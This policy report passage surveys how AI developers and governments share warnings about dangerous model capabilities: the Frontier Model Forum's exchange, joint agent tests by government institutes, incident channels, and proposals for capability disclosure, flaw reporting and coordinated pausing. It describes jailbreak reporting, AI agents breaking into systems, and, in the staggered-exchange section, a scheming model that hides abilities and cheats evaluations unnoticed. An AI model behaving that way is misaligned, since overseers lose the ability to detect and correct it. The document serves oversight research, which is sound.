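The Forum says its legal and technical arrangements keep the exchange confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law, which restricts what competitors may agree on or tell one another. The three updates it had published on the agreement by May 2026 do not explain how these protections work.

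### What outsiders can check

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had shared information covered by the agreement, such as security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for biological and cyber requests that could serve good or harmful purposes. In May, the Forum added that the sharing had led to concrete improvements across member companies.

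These claims are plausible, because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on another's. But none of the examples in the Forum's updates is a newly discovered capability. The updates also do not give the number of reports, how many concerned capabilities, or when members sent them, so it is unclear whether any capability warnings came before a model's release.

Members may have warned one another through the Forum in 2026, but the publicly known warnings reached them in other ways. Google and Microsoft received access to Claude Mythos Preview as launch partners, so they would have learned about its abilities without the Forum. Anthropic began its July search after OpenAI made a public statement, and Google apparently heard of Gemini's break-ins from Irregular.

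The Forum could answer much of this without revealing secrets by publishing, each year, the number of reports in each category and the median time between a discovery and the report to other members. Totals for all six companies would not identify the sender of a report, although a very small number of capability reports might give a clue.

### Why rivals share news of model copying

In April 2026, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported that the three companies were using the Forum to detect unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the answers of an older one. The new model can reproduce much of the older model's ability at far lower cost. OpenAI confirmed it was taking part. The other two companies and the Forum declined to comment.

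The companies have a strong commercial reason to cooperate. US officials estimated that unauthorised distillation costs American developers billions of dollars a year in profit, according to one person familiar with the findings. The companies also argue that copying is a security problem because copied models often lack safeguards. The same copiers may target all of them, so one company's evidence can help another recognise an attack. Sharing that evidence reveals little about a company's own research.

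By contrast, a company that warns others about a dangerous capability shows rivals how far ahead it is and may attract regulators' attention or delay a product, while much of the benefit goes to other people. The cooperation on distillation shows that these rivals can exchange information when they have a common opponent, but it is weak evidence that they would promptly report an alarming test result.

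Uncertainty about antitrust law limited what the companies shared even about distillation, according to people familiar with the effort. This casts some doubt on the Forum's assurance about antitrust compliance, although the law may treat shared commercial and safety problems differently. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan called for a centre where companies could exchange such information. Clearer government guidance on antitrust would also help companies share safety warnings, and it would cost the government very little.

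### Developers and evaluators outside the Forum

The agreement leaves out xAI, the French developer Mistral and every Chinese developer. It also leaves out government institutes and independent evaluators such as METR, Apollo and Irregular. This is a serious gap, because evaluators who work for several developers may be the first to see the same problem at more than one.

The Forum plans to try sharing with non-member companies, starting with other developers of the most advanced models. It also wants to set up channels with governments where needed and to distribute safety tools that are too sensitive to publish. It gave no dates for these plans.

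Three members, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, have gone further: they planned a standards body without government oversight and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* explains that the body's work would include guidelines for reporting safety and security incidents. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). The Forum's agreement may have attracted all six companies partly because it does not require them to accept common rules.

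Companies' own safety policies are a poor substitute for a binding duty to share. In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve such policies against 65 criteria. The median score for risk governance, which includes transparency, was 20%. A company that combined the best governance practices of all twelve would have scored 75%, so a lack of workable ideas does not fully explain the low scores. Most policies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions. If a company promised in such terms to warn other developers or a government, nobody could show that it had broken the promise.

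The same assessment found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors. Sharing findings could therefore weaken safeguards, because a company that learned of a dangerous capability in a rival's model might decide that releasing a similar model would add little extra risk.

### Joint tests by government institutes

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten member governments: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and renamed it in December 2025, when the UK became its coordinator, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

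By July 2025, the network had completed three joint tests. Singapore AISI's *A pilot testing exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* describes the first, in which members ran a model on two testing platforms to compare methods. The second examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes the third, which tested agents and had two parts.

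Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Participants gave two models about 1,500 tasks in nine languages and had two other models judge whether the agents behaved safely. In English, the agents passed about 40% of the time. The highest pass rate in any language was about 57% for one model and 35% for the other. In an earlier test of ordinary conversation, the best pass rates reached about 99%. The models and topics differed between the tests, so the lower pass rates are only a rough sign that agents are harder to make safe.

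One judge disagreed with human reviewers in about 23% of cases and the other in about 28%, and the judges were too lenient in most languages. An institute that relied on such a judge could miss unsafe behaviour that a human reviewer would notice.

The UK led the part on hacking. Institutes from the UK, the EU and Australia ran two openly available models on two public sets of challenges, with ten attempts at each task. They then changed one setting at a time, such as the token limit or the tools. Two findings bear directly on how much a test can miss:

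- Doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes. This finding is already dated, since Claude Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens on a harder test. The institutes had warned that it might not apply to more capable models.
- The models ran into software faults on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. If a model failed 60% of its tasks, for example, faults would cast doubt on the results for 8% to 24% of all tasks. The tasks were still solvable by other means, and the institutes thought that better models would probably have solved them.

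The published account of the third test does not name the models, and the institutes cared more about methods than results. Such work helps indirectly with unexpected capabilities. A government told that a model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts can judge the result better if it knows the other institute set up its tests in a similar way.

In July 2026, members met in Seoul and completed their first guide to good practice. The guide advises independent evaluators on choosing tests, making results comparable and bringing out a model's abilities, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Earlier that year, UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* listed questions members had not settled, including what evaluators should share and what they should withhold. The guide and the joint tests do not include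 a procedure for one institute to warn the others quickly about a dangerous result.

The United States belongs to the network, but it is the only member missing from the lists of participants in the second and third tests. That is a large gap in an exercise about advanced models, since American companies develop most of them.

### Britain's access to American models

AISI can share findings only about models it can test. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their newest models until the US government had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A US official said the government wanted to ensure American systems were secure before partners received access.

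Anthropic did not give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) described this as the second time in a month that the company had declined to submit a model. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the lack of access in a letter to a parliamentary committee, but pointed out that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

The American reasoning has some merit, because a model that can find unknown flaws gives whoever has it a temporary advantage. But British hospitals and banks use much of the same software and need the same repairs. The request also made AISI wait for CAISI, its American counterpart, which has less funding. *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a commentary in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, puts CAISI's annual budget at $15 million and AISI's at almost $90 million. Other US agencies may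 have helped with the review, which would make the difference in resources smaller.

The dispute was short. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its request (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). Narayan, the UK's AI minister, confirmed that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). AISI published results for Mythos 5.1 on 23 October. Narayan was confident about future access but admitted that a country relying on another's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

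Britain also renewed a partnership with Canada on 13 October that covers information on "frontier AI risks and capabilities", according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership* explains that the two governments will share sensitive reports through the secure channels of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that also includes Australia, New Zealand and the United States. The partnership suits capability warnings better than most of the other arrangements because it explicitly covers capabilities and provides a secure way to discuss them. The governments have not said what kind of finding would require a warning, or how soon they would have to give it.

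### The US–China incident channel

On 25 September 2026, the White House announced that the United States and China would set up a channel for "SI incidents". SI stands for super intelligence, President Trump's preferred term for AI. China confirmed the plan the next day but wrote "AI incidents". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. The governments also agreed to hold a dialogue on risks and benefits.

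In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US and China were establishing a channel that would let each side promptly warn the other about serious incidents. He also expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

Sharing findings between governments would be most clearly useful for preventing misunderstandings. Hugging Face could not tell which model had attacked it. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese ministry in the same way, Chinese officials might reasonably suspect the US government, and a quick explanation from Washington could prevent retaliation.

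Washington could give that explanation only if it knew what had happened. The commentary in Delo argues that this is the channel's main weakness, because no US federal law requires developers to report incidents or dangerous capabilities. China's government has more power over its companies, but several agencies share responsibility for AI, and many of the best technical experts work at private institutes that cannot demand access to models. The objection is strong, since a hotline between governments would not have helped Australia during the twelve weeks before OpenAI told it about the Medicare break-in.

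The announcements also do not define "incident". A dangerous ability that evaluators find in a closed test would probably not count as one, and neither government has much reason to tell its main rival about such a finding.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen later in November. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement recorded this. This agreement is separate from the incident channel.

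### Singapore's proposal for a small pilot

On 28 October 2026, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed that interested countries and organisations try out a system for reporting AI incidents. He was speaking at an online meeting of leaders from 22 countries and the European Commission, hosted by Finland and Norway. The meeting followed a declaration in September that asked for shared reporting of serious safety incidents, among other measures. The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation* noted that the leaders of the United States and China had not signed the declaration.

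Participants in Singapore's proposed AI incident reporting pilot would first agree on categories of incident and what information to share, then work out how to collect and exchange it securely. The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety* reported that Wong wanted them to learn what works and build confidence before considering a wider framework. CNA's *Interested parties, countries can come together to launch AI incident reporting pilot* reported that participation would be voluntary and small groups from several regions could take the lead, because countries regulate AI differently.

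Wong also wanted reports from the governments and businesses that use these models, because they see failures and near misses that the law may not require anyone to report. The events of 2026 support him, since outsiders were the first to disclose both the Hugging Face attack and the takeover of the German wiki. But users see only what a model does in their own work, so they would rarely discover an ability that a developer had blocked or had not yet released.

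Starting small makes sense because experts still disagree about what an AI incident is, and a large treaty organisation could spend years on definitions. But a small pilot may receive too few reports to test its rules. A type of incident that occurs on average once a year among the participants has about a 61% chance of not occurring during a six-month pilot. Participants could still test the rules by filling in the proposed forms for known incidents, such as the Hugging Face attack, Gemini's break-ins and the false tip to Philadelphia police. They would soon find out whether different countries put the same event in the same category.

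Progress since then has been slow. Finland and Norway said that expert talks would follow but set no timetable, according to EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026). On 9 November, governments and seven companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral, backed better incident reporting at a meeting called by the French president. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reported that the announcement included no timetable or penalties. The companies' support could help a pilot, but it does not commit them to joining one.

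### Companies and governments compared

Companies can probably share technical warnings faster than governments. An engineer who finds a jailbreak can send it to a counterpart at another company, who can try it the same day. A government institute first has to obtain the model, finish its tests and perhaps get permission to tell a foreign partner. The Forum has not published how long sharing takes, so this advantage is unproven.

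How openly developers and governments share findings depends on the subject. Forum members can exchange the exact wording of a jailbreak, which would be too dangerous to publish, but they have more reason to withhold news of a capability that puts them ahead of competitors. A government institute has no commercial reason to hide such a result because it does not sell models, and AISI published its Zero Energy results. But officials who see military value in a capability may want to keep the finding from other governments.

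Governments can also assess models from developers that have never agreed to share anything, as AISI and CAISI did with the Chinese model Kimi K3. The Forum receives information only from its six members, but this can include information about models that no institute has seen yet. Independent evaluators belong to neither the Forum nor the government network, so what they can share still depends largely on their contracts with developers.

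The two channels differ more clearly in accountability. AISI's director told a parliamentary committee in a published letter that the institute did not have Mythos 5.1. The Forum's members have no comparable duty to tell outsiders what they shared or did not share. Intelligence channels are also secret, but the officials who use them answer to elected governments. Developers who find a dangerous capability should therefore tell a government institute at the same time as they tell the Forum, because their competitors have neither the authority nor the responsibility to protect the public.

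## Proposals for a central office that receives capability reports

In 2024, an independent researcher who found a dangerous capability in an AI model had no obvious US government office to report it to. AI companies had to send some test results to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, but BIS was not responsible for passing them on to agencies that could respond. Kraprayoon, O’Brien and Ee (2024), in *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, asked Congress to create an office that would alert those agencies before the public learned of the danger.

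Their scheme goes by the name of coordinated disclosure of dual-use capabilities. A dual-use capability can cause harm but may also help people prevent it. A model that finds software flaws, for instance, can help either an attacker or the owner of the software. The scheme has three roles:

- Finders discover a capability. They can be a developer's own staff, a government institute, a contracted evaluator or an independent researcher.
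- The coordinator receives the reports, sorts them and passes on the serious ones.
- Defenders act on them. They include government agencies, AI companies and other businesses, such as those that make DNA to order and could screen their orders more carefully.

Kraprayoon and colleagues want capability reports to help defenders prevent the worst incidents. They also value incident reports, but these arrive after something has gone wrong.

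### The software practice and the four gaps

The scheme borrows from coordinated vulnerability disclosure in software security. A researcher who finds a flaw privately tells the software's maker or a coordinator. The maker then has a limited time, typically a few months, to fix the flaw before the researcher publishes it. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has handled such reports since 1988, including reports of flaws that affect several companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) point out in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that under this system no single company can suppress a finding indefinitely.

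O'Brien's team interviewed 66 experts and identified four gaps that kept a similar system from working for AI:

- Evaluation. Tests may miss dangerous capabilities, and experts do not agree on which capabilities are dangerous enough to report. A test that one company builds may not work on another company's model.
- Reporting. Companies fear leaks and regulators, and non-disclosure agreements discourage employees and contractors from speaking. Even checking a result can be legally risky, for example if a model works out classified information about nuclear weapons.
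- Coordination. No US office had the authority and staff to collect reports from every kind of finder and distribute them.
- Defence. Some dangers had no clear owner in government, especially models that act autonomously or deceive people.

The scheme mainly addresses the last three. It would give the coordinator 15 staff and $8 million a year to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports. Working groups for different dangers would support the coordinator, each led by an agency that knows the field. The health department would lead on biological weapons and CISA on hacking. The coordinator would take charge of autonomous models until someone found a more suitable body to do so.

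Kraprayoon and colleagues wanted to put the coordinator in BIS, partly because companies already reported to it under President Biden's 2023 executive order. That reason no longer applies, because President Trump revoked the order. They also considered CISA, which has long experience of sharing information about cyber threats, and the US AI Safety Institute, now called CAISI. Companies may speak more freely to the institute because it is not a regulator.

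### A hacking capability from discovery to response

The team illustrated the scheme with an imaginary case:

1. Partway through training, a leading AI company finds that its model has become much better at discovering and exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure. At this point only the company knows.
2. The company reports the finding to the coordinator, so the government learns of it before the model's release.
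3. The coordinator passes the report to CISA, which checks the test and finds the result alarming. CISA alerts the National Security Council, which can coordinate a response across the government. Meanwhile, the company improves its security and prepares restrictions on the model's use.
4. Federal agencies and the company use the model to find flaws in several kinds of infrastructure and get them repaired.
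5. A year later, a hostile state has a similar model and attacks. It does little damage because the most serious flaws are gone.

The example gives no dates for the first four steps and does not include the point when rival developers or the public find out. Elsewhere, the team recommended reporting deadlines and pointed to a 2022 US law that sets a 72-hour limit for reporting serious cyber incidents.

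Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview came close to this scenario. A coordinator might have got CISA access to the model sooner, but it could not have given defenders a year's head start, because a competitor's model had also completed AISI's 32-step attack by May.

Slow detection also leaves defenders less time. Suppose a rival matches a capability six months after it first appears. In the earlier example of testing every six months, evaluators take 3.3 months on average to find a capability. If reporting and checking take another two weeks, defenders have about 2.2 months left. Even instant reporting would give them only two more weeks, so a coordinator can't replace better testing.

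### What a report would contain

The team suggested that each report include:

- the name and address of the developer, or of the evaluator if it is a separate organisation
- an identifier for the model
- a label showing how sensitive the information is
- a full account of the tests for dual-use capabilities and their results, including the scope of the testing and who took part
- current and planned protections, with plans for responding to an incident
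- the computing power used in training, including the time it took, the chips, their networking, their location and who provided them

Reports would leave out the model's architecture, its training data, and the methods used to train and fine-tune it. Thieves could use these details to build a competing model, and companies would be more reluctant to report if they had to include them.

Leaving the elicitation method out of a report protects trade secrets, but it could make some findings hard to check. If a capability appears only after a certain kind of fine-tuning, an agency that does not know the method may fail to reproduce the result and dismiss a real warning. Reports should explain how the evaluators elicited the capability and give the number of runs and successes. The coordinator could share the method only with the people checking the result.

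### Why a capability is harder to fix than a software flaw

Software makers can usually fix a flaw without removing anything their customers want, but a dangerous capability in an AI model may come from the same general skill that makes the model useful. For example, a model that is good at understanding and changing code is likely to be good at finding ways to attack it.

Unlike a software flaw, which belongs to particular products, a dangerous capability may appear in every model of similar strength. The cost of training a model to a given level falls over time, so more developers will be able to reach it. If the first developer restricts access to its model, that delays the danger but does not remove it. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, people can copy them and run the model themselves, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

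A lasting fix therefore often has to happen outside the AI model. Network owners have to close the flaws it could exploit, and DNA suppliers need screening that recognises dangerous sequences even when they do not resemble known ones. This can involve thousands of organisations, many of which have never dealt with an AI developer.

It is also less clear when secrecy should end than it is for software vulnerabilities, where a coordinator can publish once a patch is ready. According to O'Brien's team, defenders have time to prepare for a new AI capability only while attackers do not know about it or cannot get a model that has it. Once attackers know about the capability and can get such a model, secrecy does little good, and it can do harm if it keeps warnings from organisations that still need to protect themselves. The coordinator of AI capability reports should give each one a review date,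 so that secrecy does not continue by default.

Jailbreaks are closer to ordinary software flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say a company can usually fix a jailbreak after learning of it, although the model keeps the underlying capability.

### Sharing early signs in stages

In *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, Pistillo and Stix (2024) of Apollo Research want developers to start reporting before a model has the full dangerous capability. They would break each capability down into the simpler skills it depends on, which they call precursory capabilities, and arrange these in zones leading up to a red line, a level of risk that is unacceptable without adequate safeguards.

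Their example is scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that conflict with its developer's. At first, the model can reason about itself and about other people's power over it. Later it can recognise that its goals differ from those people's, and that it is more likely to succeed if they do not find out. In the zones nearest the red line, it can hide its abilities in tests, even under strong oversight, and eventually cheat in evaluations without anyone noticing.

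A developer would tell its government's AI institute as soon as its own tests revealed one of these skills. Pistillo and Stix chose the institutes because they have technical staff, do not compete with developers and mostly lack regulatory powers. The EU's AI Office does have such powers, so they suggest separating the staff who receive reports from those who enforce the law. An institute would protect a report more strictly the closer the skill was to the red line, and would classify the report if necessary. It would also warn foreign institutes able to keep the information safe.

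Early reports would give defenders more time, and institutes could compare each new report with earlier ones. Early reporting would work best for capabilities that develop gradually. If a model passes through several zones between two tests, the first report may already describe the full capability. Many harmless models would also have the simplest skills, so the first zones would produce many reports with little useful information. The final zone is a greater problem for scheming, because a model that can cheat unnoticed will not trigger a report.

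### Flaw reports and protection for researchers

Independent researchers often do not know where to report a problem, and some fear legal action for looking for one. A company's terms may forbid reverse engineering or automated data collection, which a researcher might need to test its model. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, by Longpre and Appel, summarises proposals from a 2025 paper with 34 authors. Under these proposals, companies would promise not to take legal action against researchers who followed published rules, and would let them report anonymously.

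Researchers would fill in a standard AI Flaw Report, describing the system, the flaw, how to reproduce it and which policy it violates. If the flaw is in a model's answers, they would also report how often the bad answers occur. A Disclosure Coordination Center would send the report to everyone who could help fix the flaw, including developers, companies that host models and government agencies. It would also decide when to tell the public.

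A central office would be useful because a flaw in one model often affects others, and researchers may report it to only one developer. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes how recipients could subscribe to the reports they need. For instance, Meta would receive reports tagged with its Llama 3.3 model, and a government agency could ask for all reports tagged as cybersecurity.

This design suits problems in public models, which thousands of people can examine, better than capabilities in unreleased models, which independent researchers normally cannot test. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a flaw as something that allows a violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. It is unclear whether a model violates any policy when it correctly answers a dangerous question with its safeguards deliberately switched off. The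 paper's reporting system avoids this difficulty by also accepting hazards, which are conditions that may lead to an incident.

### One finding that stops several developers

A report does not by itself stop anyone from training a more dangerous model. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes that when one developer's model fails a set of dangerous-capability tests, other developers should also stop some of their work. The affected developer would stop training and releasing that model. All participating developers would pause work on similar models, restrict access to those already in use and delay related publications. They would resume once they had analysed the capability and put adequate safeguards in place.

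Alaga and Schuett describe four ways developers could be brought to pause: public pressure, a contract with one another, a shared auditor, or a law. They eventually want a law, but in the meantime they favour a shared auditor, which could notify every developer and judge when it was safe to resume.

In a survey of 51 experts, 93% agreed that developers should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. This shows support for pausing in general, but the statement did not cover whether a company should pause because of a competitor's result, which is a much greater sacrifice.

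False alarms would be expensive because they would cause unnecessary pauses. If five developers each tested a model four times a year, and each round had an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, there would be a 33% chance of at least one unnecessary pause in a year. Requiring confirmation from a second evaluator with the same error rate would reduce this to about 0.8%, assuming the two evaluators' errors are independent. But if each evaluator detects a real capability only 80% of the time, both would detect it only 64% of the time. Other developers could take temporary precautions while the second evaluator checks, and begin a full pause only after confirmation.

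A leading developer could also trigger a pause dishonestly to hold back its rivals. Alaga and Schuett suggest transparent tests and whistleblower protection as safeguards. Developers might also keep improving their algorithms during the pause, then make a sudden leap when they resume training large models. A pause cannot withdraw models whose weights have been published, so Alaga and Schuett want participating developers to keep the weights of their most advanced models private.

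### Choosing a design

The four designs differ in what triggers a report and who receives it.

| | Coordinated disclosure | Staggered exchange | Flaw reports | Coordinated pausing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A dual-use capability | An early sign of a dangerous capability | A flaw, usually in a public model | Failed tests for dangerous capabilities |
| Hub | One US office | An institute in each country | One coordination centre | An auditor or regulator in the stricter versions |
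| Intake | Mandatory for leading developers, voluntary for others | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary, by contract or mandatory |
| Sorting | By field and urgency | By distance from a red line | By tags | By whether the model fails the tests |
| Who learns first | Selected defenders | Institutes that can protect the information | Affected companies and agencies | Other developers |

Mandatory reporting matters most for a developer's own test results, because outsiders may have no other way to learn of them. It would make little sense for independent researchers, who could avoid the requirement by not testing. They need an easy form, legal protection and the option of anonymity. Anonymity would protect the leading developers less, because there are so few of them.

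An office that accepts reports from everyone risks being overloaded. Suppose 10 of 1,000 reports are serious, and a quick check flags 90% of the serious ones and 5% of the others. Staff would then have to examine about 59 flagged reports to find 9 serious ones. If the same 10 serious cases arrived among only 100 reports, staff would examine about 14 to find 9. Flaw reporting is the most vulnerable to overload because anyone can take part. Staggered exchange could also overload an institute if its first zone included common skills.

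O'Brien's team suggested giving known evaluators an electronic signature so that their reports are read first. This would save time, but an important report from an unknown researcher could wait too long. The coordinator could check a random sample of low-priority reports to see how many serious ones it was missing. The team also recommended a standard that sorts capabilities by the response they require, as CISA does with software flaws. Such a standard needs to define its levels with numbers, since one official might use "high" for a danger that could kill 10 people and another might reserve it for 1,000.

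Leaks become more likely as more people see a report. The team's proposed working group on biological weapons would bring together at least 16 government bodies. If 16 bodies each had an independent 2% chance of leaking a report, the chance of at least one leak would be 28%. Most members could receive a short warning that omits the method, a technique that Pistillo and Stix borrow from intelligence agencies. An auditor that tells developers to pause could also disclose little more than the type of model and the danger, although rivals would still learn what is possible.

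*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes sharing information about risks and protections with governments, developers, and independent experts, but sharing information about how companies develop and deploy models only with governments. The two kinds of information overlap, so someone would have to edit many reports individually.

Antitrust law is a particular obstacle to coordinated pausing because competitors would be agreeing to restrict their output. Alaga and Schuett suggest that each company make its own commitment and that an auditor or regulator relay the warnings. They warn that US courts may not accept public safety as a defence for an agreement that harms competition. Sharing capability reports through a government office is less risky, and flaw reports from outsiders probably raise the fewest problems. Kraprayoon and colleagues suggest that a non-government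 coordinator may need an exemption for safety information, either from Congress or through a written assurance from the Federal Trade Commission that it will not act.

A single national office would also give one government considerable power. US officials could use a capability to repair American networks before telling allies, or keep the finding secret for use in espionage. In September 2026, the White House asked for a delay in AISI's access to new models, which showed how this might happen. Moving the coordinator outside government would only partly solve the problem, because two of the suggested hosts, MITRE and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, run research centres that the US government funds.

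Staggered exchange is the least vulnerable to control by one government, if developers report to more than one institute. If each developer told only its own government, foreign institutes would depend on that government's willingness to share the reports. A sensible arrangement would require developers to send serious test results to at least two governments. A separate centre could handle flaws in public models, so that many jailbreak reports would not delay a warning about a new weapon capability.

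### What governments and developers had adopted by late 2026

Flaw reporting had made the most practical progress. In mid-2026, Longpre and colleagues released FLARE-AI, an open-source system that lets a researcher fill in one form and send it to several developers, coordinators and incident databases. They designed it after consulting 49 experts at 32 organisations and comparing 12 existing reporting systems. Only three of the 12 allowed anonymity, and eight coordinated with other organisations. One form had 53 fields and another had seven. FLARE-AI's form starts with six required questions, followed by others that depend on the type of problem.

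FLARE-AI can send reports into the CERT Coordination Center's existing process, so it already has part of the central structure that the 2025 paper proposed. Developers still decide whether to act on the reports they receive.

Independent researchers continued to have trouble reaching developers. Barton-Cooper says that in October 2025 he sent xAI a jailbreak that worked across many kinds of dangerous request. His evidence included redacted instructions for a chemical weapon, but he received only an automated reply. Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers, says that even its findings lead to disputes over severity and that developers may not act on them. These are only two accounts, both from people who want developers to take such work more seriously. Still, any reporting channel has failed seriously if a report about chemical weapons gets no human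 reply.

In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered specific ways to report jailbreaks. For jailbreaks involving biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, both companies required researchers to join a programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). Under OpenAI's terms, "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA." A researcher who found a jailbreak that worked on several companies' models could not be sure they were allowed to warn the other companies.

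Anthropic had more open rules for hacking. Researchers could report jailbreaks of its Fable 5 model without an agreement, warn other affected companies and publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic. The company adopted these rules after the US government reportedly suspended access to Fable 5, days after the model's launch, over a suspected jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that outside pressure explains the difference better than the severity of the danger. This is plausible, though Anthropic may also consider details about biological weapons too dangerous to handle in the same way.

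The proposal for a government office to receive capability reports had made less progress. In August, *The Closing Window* (2026) was still calling for mandatory reporting of AI capabilities to governments, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave were still calling for an independent clearinghouse for jailbreaks. The White House task force began designing a federal process in October, but it was for incidents rather than capabilities. California's law did not create a system for distributing warnings to defenders.

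Parts of the staggered exchange already existed. AISI had shared its results on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its American counterpart in 2024, Britain's partnership with Canada covered capabilities, and Google had its own alert thresholds. These arrangements did not give developers a common scale of early signs or require them to report those signs.

Coordinated pausing remained mostly an idea. Anthropic and AISI paused only their own tests after the July incidents. Irregular warned other developers about its faulty set-up, much as Alaga and Schuett had imagined a shared auditor would, but the warning did not commit anyone to stop training. Alaga and Schuett had wanted the Frontier Model Forum to make such a commitment a condition of membership, but the Forum's 2025 agreement covers only the exchange of information.
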